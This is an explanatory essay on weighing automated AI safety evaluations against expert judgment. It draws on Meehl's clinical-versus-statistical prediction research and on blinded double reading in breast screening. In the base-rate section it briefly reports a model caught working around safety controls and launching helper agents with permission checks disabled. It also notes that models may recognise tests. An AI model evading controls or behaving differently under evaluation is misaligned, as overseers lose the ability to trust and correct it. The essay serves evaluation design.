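# Combining automated AI model evaluations with human expert judgment

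## Automated evaluations, expert judgment and the ways to combine them

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model behaves dangerously or could help a person do harm. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and private firms run others. Software can handle most of the testing by sending the model thousands of prompts and scoring the answers. People with training in medicine, biology, law or computer security can also judge the answers. Software is cheap and repeatable but narrow, while experts are slow, expensive and inconsistent but sometimes notice a problem that nobody built a test for. Large developers use both, so they have to decide how much weight to give each. Psychologists and radiologists faced the same problem long before AI testers did, and much of the evidence on how to solve it comes from their fields.

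### Automated evaluations

In an automated evaluation, software runs and scores the test without a person judging individual cases. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the parts of such an evaluation in its January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A task is a single test with set inputs and success criteria. The transcript is the full record of one attempt at the task. A grader scores either the transcript or the result the model left behind. For example, it might check whether a flight reservation exists in the database, regardless of what the model told the customer. The software then combines the grades into a summary score.

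Some graders are ordinary code that looks for an exact match or runs a program's tests. Others are AI models that score another model's output using a rubric, a set of scoring criteria written by the tester. Researchers call this use of large language models (LLMs) "LLM-as-a-judge".

The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety document released with the model, contains a typical case. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages and found that 94.67% of its answers did not facilitate the harm. The figure rose to 99.53% in the consumer app, which adds standing instructions about safety. The grading was deliberately conservative. The grader counted as failures many answers that refused a request about illegal drugs and discouraged drug use, but then gave practical details meant to reduce the harm.

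A score like this measures a stand-in for the risk. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University points out that nobody tests for biological danger by carrying out an attack, so testers measure things like whether a model knows the relevant facts. Automation narrows the choice of stand-ins further. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, warns that automating pushes testers toward whatever a machine can easily score.

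Automated graders can also be faulty. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher then examined the grading and found, among other faults, that it rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after the grading was repaired and the software set-up around the model was made less restrictive.

### Expert review

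In expert review, people with relevant training judge individual cases or the evidence as a whole. In the Fable 5.1 assessment, Anthropic's policy experts read the transcripts behind the scores. They reported two habits that a pass rate would not have shown: the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, and it sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation.

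Experts can also produce their own evidence by red-teaming, which means trying to get a model to do what it should not. Anthropic had specialists work through weapons scenarios with Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model with looser safeguards, and rate its help from 0 to 4. Two of the chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0.

Disagreement on that scale is one reason not to rely on experts alone. Another is that automated tests can cover far more questions, running thousands in a few hours. RAND, an American research institute, names the cost and slowness of expert grading as a constraint on testing at scale. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) mentions an assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for which Google asked domain experts to judge a model's answers to 50 adversarial questions.

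### How often a flag is right

Measuring the accuracy of an automated grader or a person requires a reference standard, which is the answer that the study treats as correct. Radiologists can often check their readings against a later biopsy. Safety testers seldom have an equivalent, so they usually use expert labels as the standard. Those labels then count as correct even when the expert is wrong, and if a grader flags a violation that the expert overlooked, the grader's correct answer counts as an error.

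Given a standard, sensitivity is the share of real problems that a grader flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it passes. The predictive value of a flag is the share of flagged cases that are real problems. It depends on sensitivity and specificity, and heavily on how common the problem is.

Suppose testers have 10,000 transcripts, 1% of which contain a real violation, and a grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

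| | Real violation | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Grader passes | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The grader raises 585 flags, of which 90, about 15%, are real. Its error rates match its specification, but there are 99 harmless transcripts for every violation, so a small error rate on the harmless ones produces most of the flags. If 10% of the transcripts contained violations, the same grader would raise 900 true flags and 450 false ones, so two-thirds of its flags would be real.

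Real rates can be far below 1%. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety controls, or starting helper agents with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If 10,000 completions included one real case, the grader in the example would raise about 500 false flags and at most one true flag.

An expert who reads only the flagged transcripts reads 585 instead of 10,000. But the 10 missed violations are among the 9,415 transcripts that the grader passed, and spot checks are a poor way to find them. A random sample of 300 of those transcripts would contain none of the 10 about 72% of the time.

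Simple agreement hides all this. The grader in the example agrees with the reference standard on 95% of transcripts, while a grader that never flagged anything would agree on 99%. Yet studies often report agreement. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of safety in everyday conversations that include images, used Claude Opus 5.5 as its grader and had people audit 300 randomly chosen conversations. The grader matched the human verdict on safety in 269 of them, or 89.7%. That percentage does not show how many of the other 31 were missed dangers and how many were false alarms, which a tester would want to know.

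The wider evidence on AI graders is mixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong alignment with experts in many settings, though results varied widely by task, rubric and model. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) concludes that AI graders are a viable alternative to people for basic checks of quality and security. However, RAND finds that existing methods diverge from expert judgment in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields. These findings are compatible if AI graders struggle mainly with specialised cases, where expert time is also most expensive.

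### Five ways to join them

The simplest way to combine the two is to show the expert the automated result and let them decide. The expert can then use knowledge that the test left out, such as the fact that a grader was deliberately strict. The danger is anchoring, in which seeing the result first pulls the expert's judgment toward it. A related failure is automation bias, in which people give a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. Experiments in breast screening have found this bias in trained readers. Experts may also overrule a correct finding. Either way, nobody can say afterwards how much the score counted. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's judgments about marginal risk this way: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." Mowshowitz thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, but wants to know what higher number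 would have led to a different one.

Testers can avoid anchoring through blinded review, in which the expert and the machine judge separately and the reviewer cannot see the earlier verdict. A rule fixed in advance then combines the two judgments into one result. Anthropic's guide describes such rules for merging graders, in which either every grader must pass the output or a weighted total must reach a threshold.

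The rule for combining the grader's and expert's flags strongly affects the results. Suppose an expert exactly as accurate as the grader in the example reads all 10,000 transcripts blind, and the two make mistakes independently. If a violation counts only when both flag it, they find 81 of the 100 violations with about 25 false alarms, so 77% of the flagged transcripts are real violations. If one flag is enough, they find 99, but with about 965 false alarms, and only 9% of the flagged transcripts are real violations. A badly chosen rule can therefore discard some of the grader's correct flags or make the expert's correct flags hard to find among the false ones. Both rules also require paying an expert to read all 10,000 transcripts.

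Delegation saves expert time by using a rule to send each case either to the machine or to a person, and neither sees the other's answer. An automated grader can help with the sorting by giving an early sign of where expert input is needed, according to *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study. The sorting rule is the weak point. If it relies on the machine's confidence, a confident mistake never reaches a person. The experts also see only an unrepresentative selection of cases and may lose their feel for the ordinary ones.

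With arbitration, two readers judge every case, and a third person or a panel settles the cases on which they differ. This directs expert time to the contested cases but misses any error that both readers make. The mix of contested cases can also bias the arbiter. In the example, the expert and the grader would disagree on about 960 transcripts, only 18 of which contain a real violation. An arbiter who reviews them will choose "harmless" nearly every time, and may keep doing so when a real violation appears. Knowing which verdict came from the machine gives the arbiter another reason to discount it.

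Finally, the AI grader can grade every case while experts label only a sample. Testers can then use the experts' labels to estimate the grader's errors and correct the summary score, and statisticians have worked out methods for doing this. The International Network already asks evaluators to check AI graders against human judgments on a representative sample, so the labels may already exist. Testers can use the corrected score to estimate roughly how many violations there are, but not to identify which transcripts contain them.

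The correction also depends on the quality of the experts' labels. If the experts saw the grader's verdicts first, their labels will lean toward the grader, making it look more accurate than it is. The *DailySafe* audit, which included a case-by-case inspection of disagreements, has a milder version of this problem. Reviewing only the disagreements can raise agreement but not lower it, because the review can turn a mismatch into a match but cannot uncover a mistake that the grader and the auditor shared.

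### Why independence matters

Each of these arrangements is worth its cost only if the second judgment provides added signal, meaning that it improves accuracy beyond what the first achieves alone. How much it improves accuracy depends on whether the two judges make the same mistakes.

For numerical ratings one can work this out exactly. Let two equally good judges each give a score equal to the true value plus an error with variance s², and let r be the correlation between their errors. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance, and halving the sum divides its variance by four. The error variance of the average is therefore

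(s² + s² + 2rs²)/4 = s²(1 + r)/2.

If two judges' errors each have variance s² and correlate at r, the error variance of their average is s²(1 + r)/2. With r = 0, this is half the error variance of one judgment. With r = 0.8, it is nine tenths, so the second judge doubles the work but removes only a tenth of the error variance. Adding more judges helps little at that correlation, because the error variance for n judges is s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, which never falls below rs². With twenty judges and r = 0.8, it is still 81% of the error variance of one judgment.

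Two judges' errors may correlate because both follow the same faulty rubric, because both read a transcript that lacks the same context, or because one has seen the other's answer. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* notes another cause for AI graders, which is that they inherit biases of the models they assess.

The *DailySafe* audit shows how strongly mistakes can cluster. The grader answered two questions about each conversation, one on safety and one on helpfulness. It differed from the human auditors on safety in 31 conversations and on helpfulness in 36, and it matched them on both in 261. Both answers were therefore wrong by the auditors' standard in 28 conversations, whereas independent errors would have produced about four. The correlation is roughly 0.8. Some of it may arise because safety and helpfulness are themselves related, but a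 tester who counted the two answers as separate checks on the grader would have been badly misled.

The formula assumed that the judges are equally good, which is rarely true of real pairs. Testers usually hope for complementarity, meaning that the combination is more accurate than its better member alone. Vaccaro and colleagues measure this by dividing the performance of the human and AI together by that of whichever does better alone, so a ratio above 1 means the combination beat both. Beating the human alone is much easier. If an expert scores 70 on a test, an automated grader 85 and the two together 80, the pair scores 10 points higher than the expert, but the ratio is only 0.94 because the grader does better alone.

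Plain averaging can produce that result even when everyone is careful. If their errors are independent, the average of a grader and an expert is more accurate than the grader alone as long as the expert's error variance is less than three times the grader's. If the errors correlate at 0.8, that limit drops to about 1.2 times, so an expert only slightly noisier than the grader can make the average worse than the grader's own score.

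## Clinical judgment against statistical formulas

Since the 1920s, researchers have compared how well trained professionals and simple formulas predict what patients, parolees, students and job applicants will do. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, generalized these comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, asking whether a clinician or a formula predicts better when both have the same data about a person.

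In this literature, a clinician is anyone who weighs the evidence in their head, whether a psychiatrist or an admissions officer. A formula is any procedure that always gives the same answer for the same inputs, such as a regression equation, a table of past rates or a plain count of favourable signs. Meehl distinguished the kind of data from the way they are combined, and the dispute is only about the second. An interviewer's impression that a patient is withdrawn can go into an equation as a 1 or a 0, and a psychiatrist can weigh a set of test scores by intuition. Someone who reads a table of AI evaluation scores and forms an overall view of the model's safety is therefore making a clinical judgment, even though software produced every score.

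### The early comparisons

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, date the first comparison of clinical and statistical prediction to 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons and counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were in each man's favour. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Predictions based on the count were correct for 86% of the men marked as likely to succeed and 51% of those marked as likely to fail. For two prison psychiatrists, the figures were 85% and 80% for likely successes, and 30% and 51% for likely failures.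 The psychiatrists could leave doubtful men unclassified, while the statistical method classified everyone. Grove and Meehl, who mention three psychiatrists, report that they were slightly more accurate than the count on successes and much less accurate on failures.

In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation. The equation used an aptitude score and the high school record. The counsellors had both of those, plus several more tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

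Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock therapy had the most lopsided result. Hospital staff rated 30 features of each patient with schizophrenia, some as vague as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Wittman chose the weights by judgment, guided by earlier research. Across 343 patients and five grades of outcome, the resulting scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%. The psychiatrists probably had an unfair advantage, because the hospital's staff also judged how well each patient had done. The scale consisted largely of clinical impressions, but adding them up still worked far better than the psychiatrists' overall prognosis.

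### What the meta-analyses found

Grove and Meehl pooled 136 studies containing 617 comparisons, on subjects that ranged from medical diagnosis to business failures and football results. They included a study only if the clinician and the formula judged the same people and the formula had no information that the clinician lacked. In most of the studies, the clinician had more information. They took the median difference within each study and counted the study for the clinician or the formula if that difference reached a threshold, roughly the gap between getting 50% and 60% of predictions right. The formula did better in 64 studies, the clinician did better in 8, and 64 were ties.

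The eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl suspect that they came from chance and from the clinicians having extra information. Experience and length of training made little difference to how well clinicians did.

When the two methods are equally accurate, they favor the formula because it is cheaper, which is fair if one has to choose a single method. A tester who could use both should interpret ties differently, since two equally accurate methods that make different mistakes might do better together. These studies compare clinicians with formulas and mostly leave open whether combining them would improve accuracy.

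Grove, Zald and colleagues published the full analysis in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on how the researchers analyzed the data, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. Clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the data included a clinical interview. A vivid interview may lead clinicians to neglect duller but better predictors, although the studies with interviews may also have differed from the others in other ways.

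Ægisdóttir and colleagues reached a similar result in 2006 for mental health practitioners. In their strictest set, which had 48 comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. Recht reports that 52% of the comparisons favoured statistics, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured the clinicians.

In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. They measured accuracy as the correlation between predictions and later outcomes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

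| Outcome predicted | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and the organisations, and often had more information than the formulas used. Yet the formulas' correlation with job performance was more than 50% higher than the experts'. Neither method predicted performance very well. Based on the squared correlations, the formulas accounted for about 19% of the variation in job performance and the experts for about 8%.

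When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for weights that fit chance patterns in a sample, the formulas' lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes but never reversed. The near-tie in the last row of the table depends heavily on one sample of 38 students, for whom faculty ratings reached 0.74 and the formula 0.54. This sample is one of the smallest in the set and shows the experts' clearest advantage. Without it, their average would drop to about 0.38.

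### Why even crude formulas win

Formulas outperform clinicians largely because people are inconsistent. A clinician who sees the same file twice often reaches different conclusions, while a formula always reaches the same one. The psychologist Goldberg showed the effect of this inconsistency in a 1970 study, in which 29 clinical psychologists judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted an equation to each psychologist's judgments, without using the true diagnoses, and then used the equation to make the diagnoses. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that the equation was more accurate than the psychologist it was based on in 26 of the 29 cases.

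One can see why by splitting each judgment into the psychologist's usual policy, which the equation reproduces, and a departure from it. If the departures are unrelated to the truth, then

accuracy of the judgments = accuracy of the policy × consistency,

where accuracy is the correlation with the true outcome and consistency is the correlation between the judgments and the policy. A policy with an accuracy of 0.50, followed with a consistency of 0.8, gives judgments with an accuracy of 0.40. Departures would help if they reflected real insight into particular cases. However, Kuncel and colleagues cite a 2008 review by Karelaia and Hogarth in which the insight was typically zero or very small.

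Formulas also benefit from feedback. Statisticians fit them to known outcomes and can check them against new ones, whereas clinicians often never learn what happened to the people they assessed. The outcomes they do see can mislead them. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects a table to tip badly, neglects it and receives a small tip, which seems to confirm the forecast. But feedback alone doesn't make clinicians as accurate as formulas. In an earlier Goldberg study described by Grove and Meehl, judges received immediate feedback over 861 trials and still did not come close to the accuracy of an equation that gave four scores equal weight.

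That equation's success suggests that the weights hardly matter. Dawes and Corrigan built 10,000 formulas with random weights for each of five sets of predictions, fixing only whether each factor counted for or against the outcome. They also tried giving every factor the same weight. The table shows average correlations with the true outcome. Its last column gives the result for weights fitted by regression and then tested on new cases.

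| Task | Judges | Equations imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
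| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights did at least as well as the average judge on every task. Equal weights did better than random weights, and on three tasks they also beat fitted weights. Two of those three tasks used the same 90 students and ten measures, which is nine students per measure. Dawes wants at least 15 or 20 per measure before trusting fitted weights over equal ones. The psychiatric data had 861 patients for 11 scores, and fitted weights beat equal weights there.

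Crude weights work because different weightings of the same factors produce similar totals. Take two uncorrelated factors, X and Y, each with variance 1. The totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y both have variance 5, and their covariance is 4, so they correlate at 0.8 even though the weights are reversed. If X and Y themselves correlate at 0.5, as related test scores might, the two totals correlate at about 0.93.

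The factors have to be on a common scale before they are added. Adding a grade average between 3 and 4 to a test score in the hundreds barely changes the score. This may be why Grove and Meehl found that sums of raw scores did less well than fitted equations.

### Experts rate, a rule combines

Experts are still needed to decide which factors belong in the formula, whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and how a given case rates on them. Dawes thinks people are good at these tasks but bad at combining the factors into a prediction. A 1972 study by Einhorn illustrates this. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded separate features and rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients survived, but the features they had coded did predict survival once Einhorn put them into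 an equation.

The approach can also separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties groups objected. Both sides brought in ballistics experts to argue over particular bullets. Hammond and Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should do, and arrived at three measures, which were stopping power, the chance of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these measures, without being asked which they preferred, and Hammond and Adelman weighted the measures equally. They found a bullet that had more stopping power than the one in use and was less likely to injure people, and the city adopted it. All but eight bullets were plainly inferior to some other bullet, so the exact weights probably mattered less than separating facts from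 values.

AI testers could likewise ask a biologist whether each step in a model's answer is correct, whether the answer goes beyond a textbook and whether a novice could follow it, rather than how dangerous the answer is. A rule would then combine the ratings into a total. Weighting them equally would suit this field, which has very little outcome data, because equal weights don't have to be estimated from outcomes.

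The rule should not always be a sum, though. A sum lets strength on one feature make up for weakness on another, and instructions that lack an essential step may be useless however good the rest is. Testers might need a rule that requires a minimum on every feature. When a sum is unsuitable, that is a reason to change the rule rather than return to an overall impression. Grove and Meehl point out that if a supermarket adopted a complicated pricing formula, nobody would want the cashier to guess the bill.

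### The broken leg

Every formula leaves something out. Meehl imagined an equation that gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. The professor has just broken a leg and is immobilised in a hip cast, so it would be absurd to stick with 84%. Hip casts are too rare for any researcher to have included them in the equation, but there are many such rare facts, and together they could affect a fair share of cases.

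Clinicians often cite this example to defend overriding formulas in general. Grove and Meehl reply that clinicians whose overrides were mostly correct would beat the formula overall, and in the studies they rarely do. On a yes-or-no prediction, exactly one of the two is right whenever they disagree, so the clinician beats the formula only if more than half of the overrides are correct. Suppose the formula is right in 700 of 1,000 cases and the clinician overrides it in 100. The clinician gets 720 cases right if 60 of the overrides are correct, but 680 if only 40 are.

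I would put the conclusion less strongly than Grove and Meehl, who infer that such overrides tend to be wrong.

In the studies where clinicians and formulas tied, the clinicians' departures from the formula must have been right about as often as they were wrong. Many of these departures were probably ordinary disagreements caused by inconsistent weighting rather than overrides.

Grove and Meehl accept that this second group could include good overrides. Suppose 20 of the 100 departures rest on a real broken leg and the clinician is right in 16 of them, while the other 80 are noise and the clinician is right in 28. The clinician then gets 688 cases right, compared with the formula's 700. Following the formula everywhere except in those 20 cases would have raised the clinician's total to 712. In 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated these two kinds of departure. They advised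 clinicians to override the formula, but only past a high threshold.

The hip cast meets that threshold because anyone can verify it and everyone knows how it restricts movement. If an expert is 99% sure of a fact that would cut the chance of an event from 84% to 1%, the new estimate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 84%, or about 2%, so the expert is justified in overriding the formula. If a parole officer is 70% sure that a prisoner has a trait that would cut the chance of success from 84% to 50%, the new estimate is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 84%, or about 60%. Success is less likely than the formula estimated but still more likely than failure, so the formula's prediction of success should stand.

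The CORE-Bench grader that rejected correctly rounded answers was a broken leg in this sense. Anyone could check the fault, and its effect on the score was beyond dispute. Others can't check a reviewer's feeling that a model with a bad score isn't really dangerous, and they can dispute its relevance to the score. Testers can also repair a faulty grader so that nobody has to override it for the same reason again.

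The relative harm of the two errors also matters. If missing a dangerous case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, testers should flag a case once the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 21. An expert then needs much less certainty to overrule a pass than to overrule a flag.

This literature has little direct evidence on experts who may override a formula freely, and later experiments with AI systems test this better. The indirect evidence is discouraging, since Goldberg's psychologists lost accuracy by departing from their own policies, and most clinicians in the 136 studies gained little from their additional information. People also judge formulas by their obvious errors. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made such errors, although nobody had found a clinician who did better. The staff could more easily picture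 the mistakes they would have caught than the correct diagnoses they would have overturned.

### When intuition is skilled

Some experts know things that no formula contains. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) approached expert intuition from opposite sides and were surprised by how much they agreed. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out and then acted on it, often with success. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. The interviews left him confident that he knew how each candidate would turn out, but the training school's results showed that the forecasts were nearly worthless.

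They conclude that intuition deserves trust when the environment contains regular cues to what will happen and the expert has had long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Firefighting and much of medicine meet these conditions reasonably well, while long-term political forecasting does not. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. These conditions may also explain why 861 rounds of feedback helped Goldberg's judges so little, since the test profiles offered only weak cues.

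Their best example is nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot babies developing dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and compiled a list of the signs they had noticed. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the reverse of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which then went into a training programme.

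The nurses' expertise is real, but it doesn't contradict Meehl, because the researchers did not compare the nurses with a formula that used the same signs. The nurses knew what to look for, which is the knowledge Dawes said formulas have to get from people. Researchers in Klein's tradition also tend to identify experts by their reputation among colleagues, which is a weaker test than counting their correct and incorrect judgments.

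### Recht's conditions

Recht accepts the evidence for formulas but thinks the way Meehl set up the contest nearly guaranteed they would win. The problems have few possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable, and both sides are scored on their average performance over many cases.

To see why this favours statistics, take all the people who share the same data and let q be the proportion for whom the event happens. A forecaster who gives each of them the probability p has an average squared error of

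q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and the other term is zero only when p equals q. So the best forecast is the event's rate in that group, which a statistician can estimate by counting past cases. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of metric determines which procedure is best.

The same algebra shows how accurate an expert's adjustments have to be. Suppose an expert raises half of the forecasts in one such group by 20 points and lowers the rest by 20, which implies a gap of 40 points between the halves. The adjustments reduce the average error only if the real gap is more than 20 points. An expert who sees a real difference but exaggerates it more than twofold therefore makes the forecasts worse.

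Recht describes the contest as rigged, which is a little too strong. The clinicians in most of the 136 studies had information that the formulas lacked, so the math didn't guarantee that they would lose. Scoring by averages isn't arbitrary either. Grove and Meehl imagine a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and can choose between a revolver with one bullet and one with five. The odds matter even though the prisoner will play only once.

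Recht is more persuasive on what happens outside these conditions. Professionals may weigh benefits to a person that the score leaves out. Formulas also become less accurate as the world changes, and some medical risk scores stay in use for decades after they stop working well. Kuncel and colleagues reply that the demands of most jobs change slowly and that a formula still works when the weights of its factors shift, unless a factor reverses direction. This is less reassuring for AI testers, because if models learn to recognise tests, a perfect record of refusals could change from a good sign to a warning.

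### Rare and severe harms

Some AI testing fits Recht's conditions well. Whether an answer breaks a policy on illegal drugs is a yes-or-no question, the transcript is already text, and testers have thousands of cases to average over. If they also have labels they trust, Meehl's result should apply. A fixed rule should combine the scores, and experts should overrule it only for faults that others can check.

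Whether a model will help somebody carry out a mass-casualty attack is a different kind of question. Suppose developers had released 30 models and none had led to such an attack. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record would still be compatible with a risk of nearly 10% per model. Because the record would contain no attacks, nobody could fit a formula to it that distinguished dangerous models from safe ones.

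Experts are no better placed than a formula to predict which models will contribute to a catastrophe. Nobody has had repeated practice at this with feedback, so by Kahneman and Klein's standard nobody has a trained intuition for it. A formula's weakness is not evidence that experts do better. Dawes encountered the same mistake in a dean who dismissed a formula's correlation of 0.4 as next to nothing, when the admissions committee's was 0.2.

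Experts do get feedback on parts of the question. A chemist has seen procedures fail and knows why, and a security specialist finds out quickly whether an exploit runs. Both are therefore much better placed to rate whether the steps in a model's answer would work than to estimate whether an attacker would find the money, persist and escape notice. If testers collected these ratings separately and combined them by a fixed rule, they would gain consistency, though without data on outcomes they could not show that the total tracked the real danger. They could also see where experts disagree. For example, the chemists who disagreed about Mythos 5.1 may have disagreed about the chemistry, or only about whether anyone could use it.

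## Second readers who see the first answer in breast screening

The studies of clinicians and formulas mostly compare answers that each side reached alone, but an expert who reviews an automated evaluation may already have seen the score. The largest body of evidence on how much this matters comes from breast screening. Many European programmes have two people read every mammogram (a breast X-ray), and some show the second reader the first reader's decision while others hide it. More recently, researchers have run similar comparisons with an AI giving the first answer.

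### Double reading in England

Each reader decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Of the women screened in England, readers want to recall about one in 20, and fewer than one in 100 turn out to have cancer. Disagreements go to arbitration. Researchers have estimated that this system finds more cancers than a single reader would and recalls fewer women. But the cancers that only the second reader finds tend to be smaller and of lower grade, so specialists still argue about how much the second reading is worth.

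Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied the records of 1,119,191 women screened at 43 English centres between 2012 and 2014. The screening software has a blinding option that replaces the first reader's opinion with the word "Entered". Readers at 14 centres nearly always used it, readers at 23 almost never did, and practice at the other six was mixed. Overall, the second reader was blinded for 34% of the women.

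When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader saw no need for a recall, seeing that decision made no difference. Second readers recalled 2.32% of those women with the decision visible and 2.33% with it hidden.

A second reader who agrees with a visible recall may be right, since the first reader's mark can draw attention to a real tumour. But agreement usually sends the woman straight to further tests, while disagreement gets her mammogram another look. Across all screenings, second readers disagreed with 38.6% of the first reader's recalls when they couldn't see the decision and 33.0% when they could. The first reader recalled about 53 women per 1,000, so showing the decisions meant that roughly three fewer women per 1,000 got that extra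 look.

Centres that blinded the second reader recalled slightly fewer women in the end, 3.96% compared with 4.16%. A higher share of the recalled women had cancer, 22.1% compared with 20.6%. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women at centres with blinding and 0.86% at centres without, a difference that could easily be chance. Sensitivity, counting cancers that came to light in the three years after screening, was 82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without.

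It isn't clear that blinding caused the drop in recalls. First readers, who make their decisions before the second reader does, also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% compared with 5.35%). Second readers recalled 4.73% when blinded and 5.18% when not, so the gap among first readers was more than half as large. Some centres may have had more experienced readers or different patients. Cooper and colleagues also suggest that first readers may behave differently when they know a colleague will see their decision. The six mixed centres showed a similar drop in recalls, but the readers there chose when to switch blinding on.

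The evidence of copying is stronger. Readers at the unblinded centres didn't recall more of the women whom the first reader had cleared, which they would have done if they had just been readier to recall women.

How much second readers copy the first reader may depend on who the first reader is. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) analysed 83,265 examinations by 11 readers in north-east Scotland, where the second reader is initially blinded but can choose to see the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did, and less often with those who had less. Pairs that agreed more did not find measurably fewer cancers. However, the data did not show which second readers had looked at the first opinion, and the study had no figures for cancers found between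 screenings, which would include those missed because a second reader copied an all-clear.

### The same comparison without arbitration

A screening region in the south of the Netherlands ran a cleaner comparison between 2009 and 2011. Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) report in *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred* that the readers alternated monthly between the two methods, producing 44,491 blinded and 42,996 unblinded screenings. The same readers and centres therefore contributed to both groups. The region had no arbitration at the time, so it recalled a woman if either reader wanted to.

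| | England, blinded | England, unblinded | Netherlands, blinded | Netherlands, unblinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recalls, as a share of women screened | 3.96% | 4.16% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Recalls that found no cancer, as a share of women screened | 3.1% | 3.3% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Sensitivity | 82.4% | 82.6% | 83.1% | 75.5% |

In one region of the Netherlands, hiding the first reader's result from the second raised recalls and increased sensitivity by almost eight percentage points. It also led to more false alarms. Biopsies that found no cancer rose from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 screenings when guided by ultrasound, and from 4.7 to 5.9 when guided by X-ray. The region switched to blinded reading in 2015, according to *Trends in the pre-operative diagnosis and surgical management*.

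The opposite effects on recalls follow largely from the combination rules. When one reader is enough to recall a woman, a second reader who copies a recall doesn't change the outcome. Assuming that first readers behaved the same way in both kinds of month, seeing the first decision can lower sensitivity only by making second readers less likely to recall women whom the first reader passed. The Dutch result therefore suggests that second readers were more reluctant to recall a woman when they could see that the first reader had passed her.

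The English figures show no such effect. Second readers who could see the first reader's decision caught 0.79 cancers per 1,000 women that the first reader had missed, compared with 0.76 when the decision was hidden. These rates come from subtracting the cancers found by first readers from the total. One possible but untested explanation is that an English second reader who disagrees only triggers another look, while a Dutch one sent the woman to hospital against a colleague's visible judgment.

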